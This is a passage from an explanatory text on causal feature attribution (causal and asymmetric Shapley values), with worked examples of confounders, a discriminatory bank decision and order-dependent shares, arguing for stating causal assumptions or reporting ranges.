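Data alone can seldom supply this knowledge. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, point out that many causal models usually fit the same observations but predict different effects of interventions. Martin and Haufe, however, could use an algorithm to find the causal graph from the data when they simulated 3,000 linear systems with noise that was not normally distributed. The algorithm depends on this kind of noise.

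Even the correct graph doesn't always determine the causal shares. Suppose X1 affects X2 and an unmeasured confounder affects both. In model A with x = (1, 1.5), the causal share of X1 is 4 if the confounder has no influence, and 2 if it accounts for half of the 0.8 correlation. If its influence is strong enough to hide a negative effect of X1 on X2, the share is below zero. The graph and the data on X1 and X2 are the same in all three cases, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. The analyst would need an experiment, a measurement of the confounder or a further assumption.

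A graph of the features can also leave out what matters about a decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan. Her credit played no part, because the bank never checked it. But the bank approves all men with good credit and no one else, as would a bank that checked credit first. If gender and credit are independent and each is as likely to be favourable as not, the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are all −1/8 for her gender and −1/8 for her credit.

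Urbaniak and colleagues separate the two by including the credit check in the causal model. They then ask what would have happened if Alice had been a man, while holding fixed that she never failed a check. This requires knowing the steps the bank took to reach its decision and how its applicants' features are related.

Kumar and colleagues consider asymmetric values' dependence on prior knowledge a limitation, while Rozenfeld sees it as a strength. Frye and colleagues also defend the method's flexibility, but warn that incorrect causal information cancels its benefits and that an expert in the subject should check that information first.

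The lender that subtracts 100 points from anyone who lives in a certain district illustrates Kumar and colleagues' worry. For the applicant considered earlier, the asymmetric shares are −30 for ethnic group and −20 for district if ethnic group comes first. If district comes first, they are 0 for ethnic group and −50 for district. A lender under investigation would have an obvious reason to prefer the second order. Both orders can be legitimate, since the first measures the total disparity between the groups and the second measures what remains after accounting for district, but a chart that shows only one could easily mislead.

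Stating the causal order at least lets others object to it and repeat the calculation. That is an advantage over interpreting marginal or conditional shares as real-world effects without saying which causal structure would make that interpretation correct. It doesn't help with questions about prediction or about edits to the inputs, because their answers don't depend on the causal graph.

When an analyst wants real-world effects but can't determine the causal graph, a range is more informative than a single explanation. Across the four causal structures considered earlier for model B, X1's causal credit runs from 2 to 9 and X2's from 18 down to 11, so X2 gets more than X1 in every case. The analyst could report that ranking with some confidence and add that the size of X1's share depends mostly on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.
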